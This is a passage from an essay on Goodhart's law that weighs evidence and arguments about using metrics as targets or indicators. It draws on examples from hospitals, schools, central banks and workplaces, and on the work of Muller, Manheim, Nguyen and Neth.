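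Both the successes and the failures involved strong penalties. English hospitals treated more patients when managers could lose their jobs, while Chicago's penalties led some teachers to alter answer sheets. One difference may be how easily a single person could cheat unnoticed. A teacher alone with a pile of answer sheets can change a class's score in an hour. Falsifying a long hospital waiting list requires several people to cooperate, and the patients know how long they have waited. The ambulance services fit this explanation, since staff could rewrite a response time of eight and a half minutes, and few patients would have timed the crew.

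The contrast between hospitals and schools may also come partly from what researchers measured. The Kentucky study used a second test of the same subject, which can detect fairly small exaggerations in scores. The hospital studies relied mainly on deaths, which are rare and affected by many things besides waiting. If researchers had tracked pain, disability and lost sight as closely as the national test tracks reading, they might have found more harm from the waiting-time targets, or more benefit. In Texas, the national test and pupils' later earnings led to different conclusions about the same schools, and both were probably right. Scores rose by more than pupils' knowledge did, but in the schools under threat, the real gains still helped pupils ten years later.

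## Whether a metric should be an indicator or a target

Supporters and critics of targets can both cite the hospital and school studies, which found real gains from some targets and serious gaming of others. Critics want measures to remain indicators that inform people's judgement. Supporters reply that people make mistakes in judgement too, and that these mistakes are easy to miss when nobody measures results. Others accept that organisations will set targets, so they try to design better ones.

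### Muller's case against rewarding the number

Jerry Muller, an American historian, took up the subject after chairing a university department. According to *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* in strategy+business, he had to compile more and more information that nobody read. He was also pressed to add statistical appendices to a report so that it would look as rigorous as other departments' reports.

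In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), Muller accepts that metrics can usefully complement judgement based on experience. He objects to *metric fixation*, which he describes in an article adapted from the book (Muller, 2018) as the belief that standardized numbers can and should replace such judgement, and that the best way to motivate people is to reward or punish them for their measured performance.

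Muller contrasts surgeons who compare their results to learn from one another with surgeons whose results are public. Some in the second group refuse to operate on difficult patients. Suppose that a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients a year, of whom 1% die, and 10 difficult ones, of whom 20% die. Her overall death rate is 2.9%. If she refuses the difficult patients, it falls to 1%, although she is no better at surgery. If half of those ten patients would die without an operation, her refusal leads to three more deaths a year.

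A hospital could instead compare the number of deaths among each surgeon's patients with the number expected for similar patients. This would remove the advantage of refusing difficult cases, but only if the records showed how ill each patient was. Muller argues that a standardized measure can't fully capture which cases are harder, so someone who knows the work has to interpret it.

Muller also believes that metrics take time away from work and discourage risky projects. In an essay on the same theme, he points out that the intelligence analysts who located Osama bin Laden failed every month for years before they succeeded. This shows that a monthly count of results is useless for such work. But a team that was never going to find him would have had the same record until then, and one success doesn't show how often managers can tell such teams from those that will succeed.

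Another of Muller's examples concerns Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. In 2009 it began publishing which hospitals had unusually many patients returning within 30 days of discharge, and it later fined those hospitals. He reports that about half of the subsequent fall in readmissions came from hospitals treating returning patients as outpatients. That is strong evidence of gaming, but the other half of the fall may have been a real improvement.

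Undark's *Measure for Measure* (2018), a review of Muller's book, criticises him for relying too much on anecdotes. Anecdotes of gaming rarely show whether the organisation would have done better without the measure.

### Judgement has errors of its own

In *What counts, and what gets counted*, Chivers (2018) objects that Muller never properly explains how else to judge people's performance. Muller himself lists reasons for distrusting judgement. Psychologists have documented many biases in it, groups that have suffered discrimination associate it with prejudice, and citizens suspect that some public institutions serve their own staff. The public's distrust was sometimes deserved. In another review of the book, Donald Roth writes that nepotism and corruption were widespread in public institutions in the early 20th century, when metrics were gaining favour.

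Research supports part of this reply. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of experts' predictions with those of a formula or fixed rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 invented job applications. Applicants with typically white names received about 50% more replies than equally qualified applicants with typically black names.

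These findings support using measures, but not necessarily rewarding people for scoring well on them. A formula that predicts well from old records may do worse once people know it will be used to make decisions about them. A formula can also reproduce the prejudice in its data, though outsiders can test a formula for prejudice more easily than they can test a manager's intuition.

Both sides cite the campaign against infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins, as support for their view. Chivers reports that such infections had killed 32,000 people a year in American hospitals. Doctors then drew up a short checklist for inserting the tubes and monitored whether staff followed it, and infections fell by 66% in the hospitals that adopted it. Muller argues that the campaign succeeded because it used measurement to support goals that the staff already shared.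 Chivers replies that many clinicians at first opposed the checklist as a threat to their autonomy, and that these infections had commonly been considered inevitable.

The case is good evidence against leaving experienced people to judge unaided. It's weaker evidence for targets, because the hospitals introduced a better procedure at the same time, which could have prevented infections even without rewards tied to the results.

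### A difference of degree

Muller's distinction between using metrics to inform people and using them to reward people is hard to maintain, because an indicator is useful only if it can change a decision, and somebody usually cares what is decided. In one of his examples of harmless use, a police department sends more patrol cars where more crimes are reported. But a district commander who wants more cars then has a reason to record every crime, or to exaggerate. If her promotion depended on falling crime, she would instead have a reason to leave crimes out or understate them.

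The optimization pressure on a measure depends on its weight in a decision and on how much the decision matters to the people it affects. A measure with a tenth of the weight in a decision that matters ten times as much gives people about the same reason to manipulate it. Calling the measure an indicator rather than a target doesn't change this. But a committee that considers many things before promoting someone puts less pressure on each of them than a committee that promotes whoever has the highest score puts on that score.

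Other people can also turn an indicator into a target without the publisher's consent. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the law school rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine. A school that dropped in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Many schools with specialized missions, such as serving local minority communities, gave them up and concentrated on the grades, test scores and employment rates that the ranking counted.

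Organisations sometimes change a measure's purpose. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a reading test for British Year 1 pupils, aged five or six. Its designers wanted to identify children who might struggle with reading, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. Even a safety limit can become a target. When regulators limited the hours airline crews could work and required airlines to record them, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible. Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before.

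### From money growth to inflation

What to target may matter more than whether to have a target. After the disappointments with monetary targets, New Zealand began targeting inflation directly around 1990. Britain followed in 1992, and many other countries later did the same.

Money growth was an *intermediate* target. Central banks wanted to control it only because they expected it to determine inflation, according to a relation like this:

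inflation ≈ money growth + change in velocity − growth in output

Velocity is how often people spend each unit of money in a year. If output grows by 3% and velocity is constant, money growth of 5% produces inflation of 2%. If people then decide to hold larger deposits and velocity falls by 4%, a central bank that keeps money growth at 5% will push inflation down to −2% or cause a recession. A central bank that targets inflation of 2% would let money grow by 9%. Because a change in velocity breaks the link between money and inflation, it undermines a money growth target but not an inflation target.

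A central bank with an inflation target can still use money growth as an indicator, alongside wages, rents and surveys. It needs them because interest rates take a year or two to have their full effect, so it has to act on a forecast. The bank has a target for the result but uses its judgement about how to reach it. The target also makes the bank accountable. If British inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, for example, the governor of the Bank of England has to explain why in a public letter.

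Goodhart's original law still applies, but the collapse of the statistical regularity is harmless because it results from the policy working. A good thermostat keeps a house at 20°C in any weather, so fuel use over the winter has almost no correlation with indoor temperature, even though burning fuel heats the house. Similarly, if a central bank always offsets inflationary pressure in time, past data will show little relation between interest rates and inflation.

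Inflation targeting can fail. Inflation also fell in the 1990s in countries without a formal target, including the United States, so targeting can't fully explain the decline. Before the 2008 financial crisis, low inflation gave little indication of the risks that banks were taking. Governments can also falsify the figures, as Argentina's did for several years from 2007. In Britain, the central bank doesn't compile the inflation figures used to judge it, so it can't cheat simply by altering them.

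### Hiding, randomizing and choosing measures afterwards

Many organisations have no measure as close to their goal as inflation is to a central bank's. Manheim describes several ways to make a weaker measure harder to game. He supports them with arguments and examples, not trials, and each has a drawback.

The simplest is secrecy, which stops people from exploiting flaws they know about. Pupils who know the syllabus but not the exam questions have to learn most of the syllabus. This works only if people understand the goal, since otherwise they won't know what to work on. Secrecy also weakens as people see who is rewarded, so Manheim thinks it is more useful for measures that change after each use, such as an exam with new questions every year. The people who know the secret may also leak it.

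Randomization makes it risky to concentrate on one measure. Suppose that an employer has five measures of good work. A shortcut raises one of them by 10 points and costs an employee effort worth 4 points. Honest work raises all five by 10 points and costs effort worth 6 points. The employee's average gain is:

| Measure that counts | Gain from the shortcut | Gain from honest work |
|---|---|---|
| One that she knows in advance | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
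| One of the five, drawn at random afterwards | 2 − 4 = −2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

Averaging all five measures would have the same effect on her gains, but the employer would have to collect five measurements instead of one. The random draw is sometimes unfair, because an employee who does well on four of the five measures can lose her bonus when the employer draws the fifth. Employees may also find it harder to see how effort leads to reward, which weakens their motivation.

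The employer can also choose the measures after the work is finished and leave out any that employees have obviously gamed. Employees then have less reason to game a measure, because it may not count. But an employer with this power can choose the measures that favour her friends or justify a decision she has already made. Manheim suggests announcing a list of measures in advance and only dropping or reweighting them afterwards, or letting an uninvolved third party decide. Even then, employees don't find out which measures counted until it is too late to adjust their work.

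Manheim points out that public authorities have a heavier duty to be fair and resist corruption than private companies do. A company might reasonably choose the criterion for a small bonus by lot, but it would be much harder to defend closing a school based on a criterion chosen that way.

### Why more measures may not help

A common response to a flawed measure is to add others, which Manheim calls diversification. One problem it addresses is the neglect of whatever the first measure leaves out. Manheim argues that if a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of other subjects, such as the time spent on art classes, reduces the pressure to abolish those subjects.

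The other problem is error in the measures that already exist. Suppose that an evaluator averages k measures of the same goal, each with an error variance of s², and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two. Then

error variance of the average = s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If s² is 1 and the errors are independent, averaging four measures reduces the variance to 0.25. If r is 0.5, averaging four measures reduces it only to 0.63, and averaging 16 reduces it only to 0.53. If r is 1, extra measures don't reduce it at all, because they all have the same error.

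The same applies to gaming. Manheim notes that testing more subjects doesn't prevent cheating if pupils can cheat in all of them, and it takes up more class time. To make cheating harder, a school authority would need a measure that the same trick doesn't affect, such as an inspector's conversation with a few pupils. Manheim recommends combining figures with human judgement in this way. However, people can flatter an inspector, and colleagues who rate each other for a limited number of bonuses may turn on one another.

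Each new measure also gives the evaluator another set of loopholes to look for, and employees may no longer know what to concentrate on. Combining the measures into one number can hide important differences. Suppose that in school A, 80 native speakers average 70 on a test and 20 pupils still learning the language average 50. In school B, 40 native speakers average 72 and 60 learners average 52. Both groups do better in school B, but its overall average is 60, compared with 66 for school A. An authority that publishes each group's results separately avoids the mistake of judging school A to be better.

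### Limits, audits and held-out measures

Harm often comes from too much optimization pressure, so an organisation can reward people for reaching a standard instead of raising a measure as far as possible. Manheim expects salespeople with a fixed sales target to be less likely to steal credit from colleagues or alienate customers, but acknowledges that people may cheat to avoid falling short. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales quotas opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

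A fixed standard removes the pressure on people who have passed it and concentrates it on those just below. Suppose one firm pays £12.50 for each point on a measure and another pays £1,000 for reaching 80 points. An employee with exactly 80 points earns the same at both. At the first firm, another point always earns £12.50. At the second, it earns £1,000 for an employee with 79 points and nothing for one with 85. A fixed standard is therefore safest where few people are near it or where the last few points would be hard to fake. Caution is also needed when people select among options that don't react to the metric, because how strongly they can safely select depends on the tail of the error distribution.

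Audits prevent a different kind of gaming, the falsification of records. If a false record is worth £1,000 to an employee, and auditors check 5% of records and detect 80% of the false ones they check, she has a 4% chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed £25,000 to make falsification unprofitable on average. Checking twice as many records would halve the necessary penalty. But an audit can't detect a teacher who drills her pupils on the usual questions and reports their scores honestly.

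A held-out measure can detect drilling, but only while nobody has a reason to prepare for it. If an authority starts punishing schools for poor results on the held-out test, that test becomes a second target. The authority can avoid this by using the test to decide whether to keep the original target, not to judge individual schools.

A small sample is enough to show whether scores on the rewarded test are rising faster than scores on the held-out one. Suppose an authority tests 25 pupils in each of its 100 schools, and scores within each school have a standard deviation of 15. The average for one school has a typical sampling error of 3 points, which makes it a poor basis for rewards. The average across all the schools has an error of only 0.3 points, which is accurate enough for the comparison between tests.

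The United States has a policy of this kind. Since 2003, states that accept the main federal grant for schools with poor pupils have had to take part in NAEP, the national test that RAND's researchers compared with the tests in Kentucky and Texas. State politicians may care about their state's rank, but a teacher has little to gain from preparing pupils for a test that only a sample of them take.

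The authority must also avoid reusing the held-out measure too often. If it tries twenty versions of a target and keeps the one that does best on that measure, the result will overstate how good that version is, for the same reason as in Hu and Tang's experiments with reused questions. Writing new questions for each comparison would solve this but take more work.

### When people forget what the measure stood for

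All these methods assume that people know the difference between the measure and the goal, and game the measure when doing so benefits them. But people can also forget the difference. A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the score on a customer survey *is* customer satisfaction. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this *surrogation* in 2012.

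In experiments, people in the role of managers tended to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself, and paying them according to the measure made this worse. The tendency persisted without the payment, and even when pursuing the measure cost participants money, so greed alone can't explain it. Payment had less effect when it depended on several measures of the strategy instead of one.

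A later study by Paul Black and three colleagues found surrogation even when managers were simply given a measure that had no special bearing on their pay. This is a problem for Muller's position, because removing rewards reduces surrogation but doesn't prevent it. In other experiments, managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation, but taking part in the discussion without a say in the choice didn't seem to help. Letting people explain their decisions in words also reduced it. Such experiments can isolate a cause, but they can't show how strong the effect is after years in a job, when a manager has had many chances to see the measure fail.

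In the American philosopher Nguyen's definition, *value capture* occurs when someone with rich or still-developing values adopts a simplified version of them from outside, often a metric, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. He describes a couple who, on holiday with friends, skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached their daily step goal.

A metric can become a target even when no reward is attached to it. The United Nations published its Human Development Index ranking of countries with a long report warning that the ranking grossly oversimplified quality of life. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that governments largely ignored the warnings and became intensely concerned with their rank, although nothing concrete depended on it.

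Using a step counter isn't value capture if its owner regularly asks whether more steps are making her healthier and happier, and changes or drops the target if they aren't. But Nguyen suspects that many people start this way and gradually stop asking. They may still say they care about health, but in practice they judge each day by its step count.

It's less obvious what is wrong with value capture when people choose it freely. Many people buy a step counter because they want it to motivate them. Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, but he argues that it has a hidden drawback. People find out what suits them by trying an aim, noticing whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and adjusting it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to master ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy climbing when he looked instead for elegant routes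 he could climb with control. A metric that an institution designed to be easy to count and compare can't reflect such personal discoveries, and someone who adopts it unchanged has no reason to make them.

The argument is persuasive for hobbies and careers, where people differ in what they find worthwhile, but weaker where everyone wants the same result. Patients don't benefit when surgeons adapt hygiene rules to suit their own personalities, and the central-line checklist worked partly by limiting their freedom to do so.

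### What exactly goes wrong

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees with Nguyen that something is wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what. By definition, a proxy leaves out part of what people value, yet it may be the only practical basis for a decision. Neth therefore asks when maximizing a proxy leads to a worse result.

Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimization eventually drives every feature omitted from the proxy to its minimum. They proved that this can cause unlimited harm, but their condition excludes any goal that limits how bad things can get. Neth replaces it with a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy must then leave things worse than they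 are now.

In Neth's example, the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

Only happiness is measurable, so it becomes the proxy. Maximizing it raises happiness to 4.25 and leaves no beauty, for a total value of 4.25. If the world started with 3 of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its total value rises from 4 to 4.25, despite the loss of all beauty. Actual Balance holds only in the first case.

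The best possible world has 3.32 of each and a value of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy falls 2.39 short of this in both cases, so Neth reasons that measuring and pursuing the full goal is better if doing so reduces the value by less than 2.39.

Neth's condition explains why someone who already has friends, interests and reasonable health risks more by living for a step count than someone with little to neglect. But it applies only to optimization that continues to the end, and Neth accepts that a proxy can help in the short run. The condition is therefore a better argument for using proxies in moderation than for giving them up. It also judges the outcome by a fixed standard. If value capture has changed what a person cares about, she may see no loss, and others have to decide whether her old values or her new ones should count.

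One remedy Neth considers is pursuing several proxies at once, as some machine-learning researchers do, but this fails if all of them omit the same important feature. He finds it more plausible to stop pursuing a proxy whenever things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether life, or a school, is improving. But the damage may appear late or have a cause other than the proxy. Surrogation and value capture also make this remedy harder to apply, because they weaken that sense. A head teacher who has come to equate test scores with education will see no reason to stop while the scores are rising.

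### Terms on which the sides could agree

Muller and Manheim are closer than Muller's word "tyranny" suggests. Muller concludes, as quoted in strategy+business, that the issue is "metrics as informing judgment" rather than a choice between metrics and judgment. Manheim wants to improve metrics, but he advises against rewarding people for a measure if the distortion would do more harm than the extra effort would do good. He also cites research by the economist Imran Rasul and others in which civil servants did better with more autonomy. In such cases he would keep the measure as feedback, for example by asking the people who do best on it to advise those falling behind.

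Supporters and critics of targets could both accept one if the easiest way to raise the measure is also useful work, if someone independent produces or checks the figures, and if the organisation protects the important things that the target leaves out. A limit on waiting times for eye patients would meet the last condition only if it covered follow-up appointments as well as first ones. If these conditions aren't met but the measure still reveals something that experienced people miss, as with infections, it is better used as an indicator. The people who use it should be free to explain an unusual result, but should have to give reasons for disregarding it.

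Critics and supporters of targets would still disagree about who has to prove their case. Critics want evidence that a target will do good before anyone's job depends on it, while supporters want evidence that professionals do well enough without one. An authority could settle particular cases by introducing a target in randomly chosen districts and comparing them with the rest on a held-out measure. The two sides would have to agree beforehand which results would lead the authority to withdraw the target.
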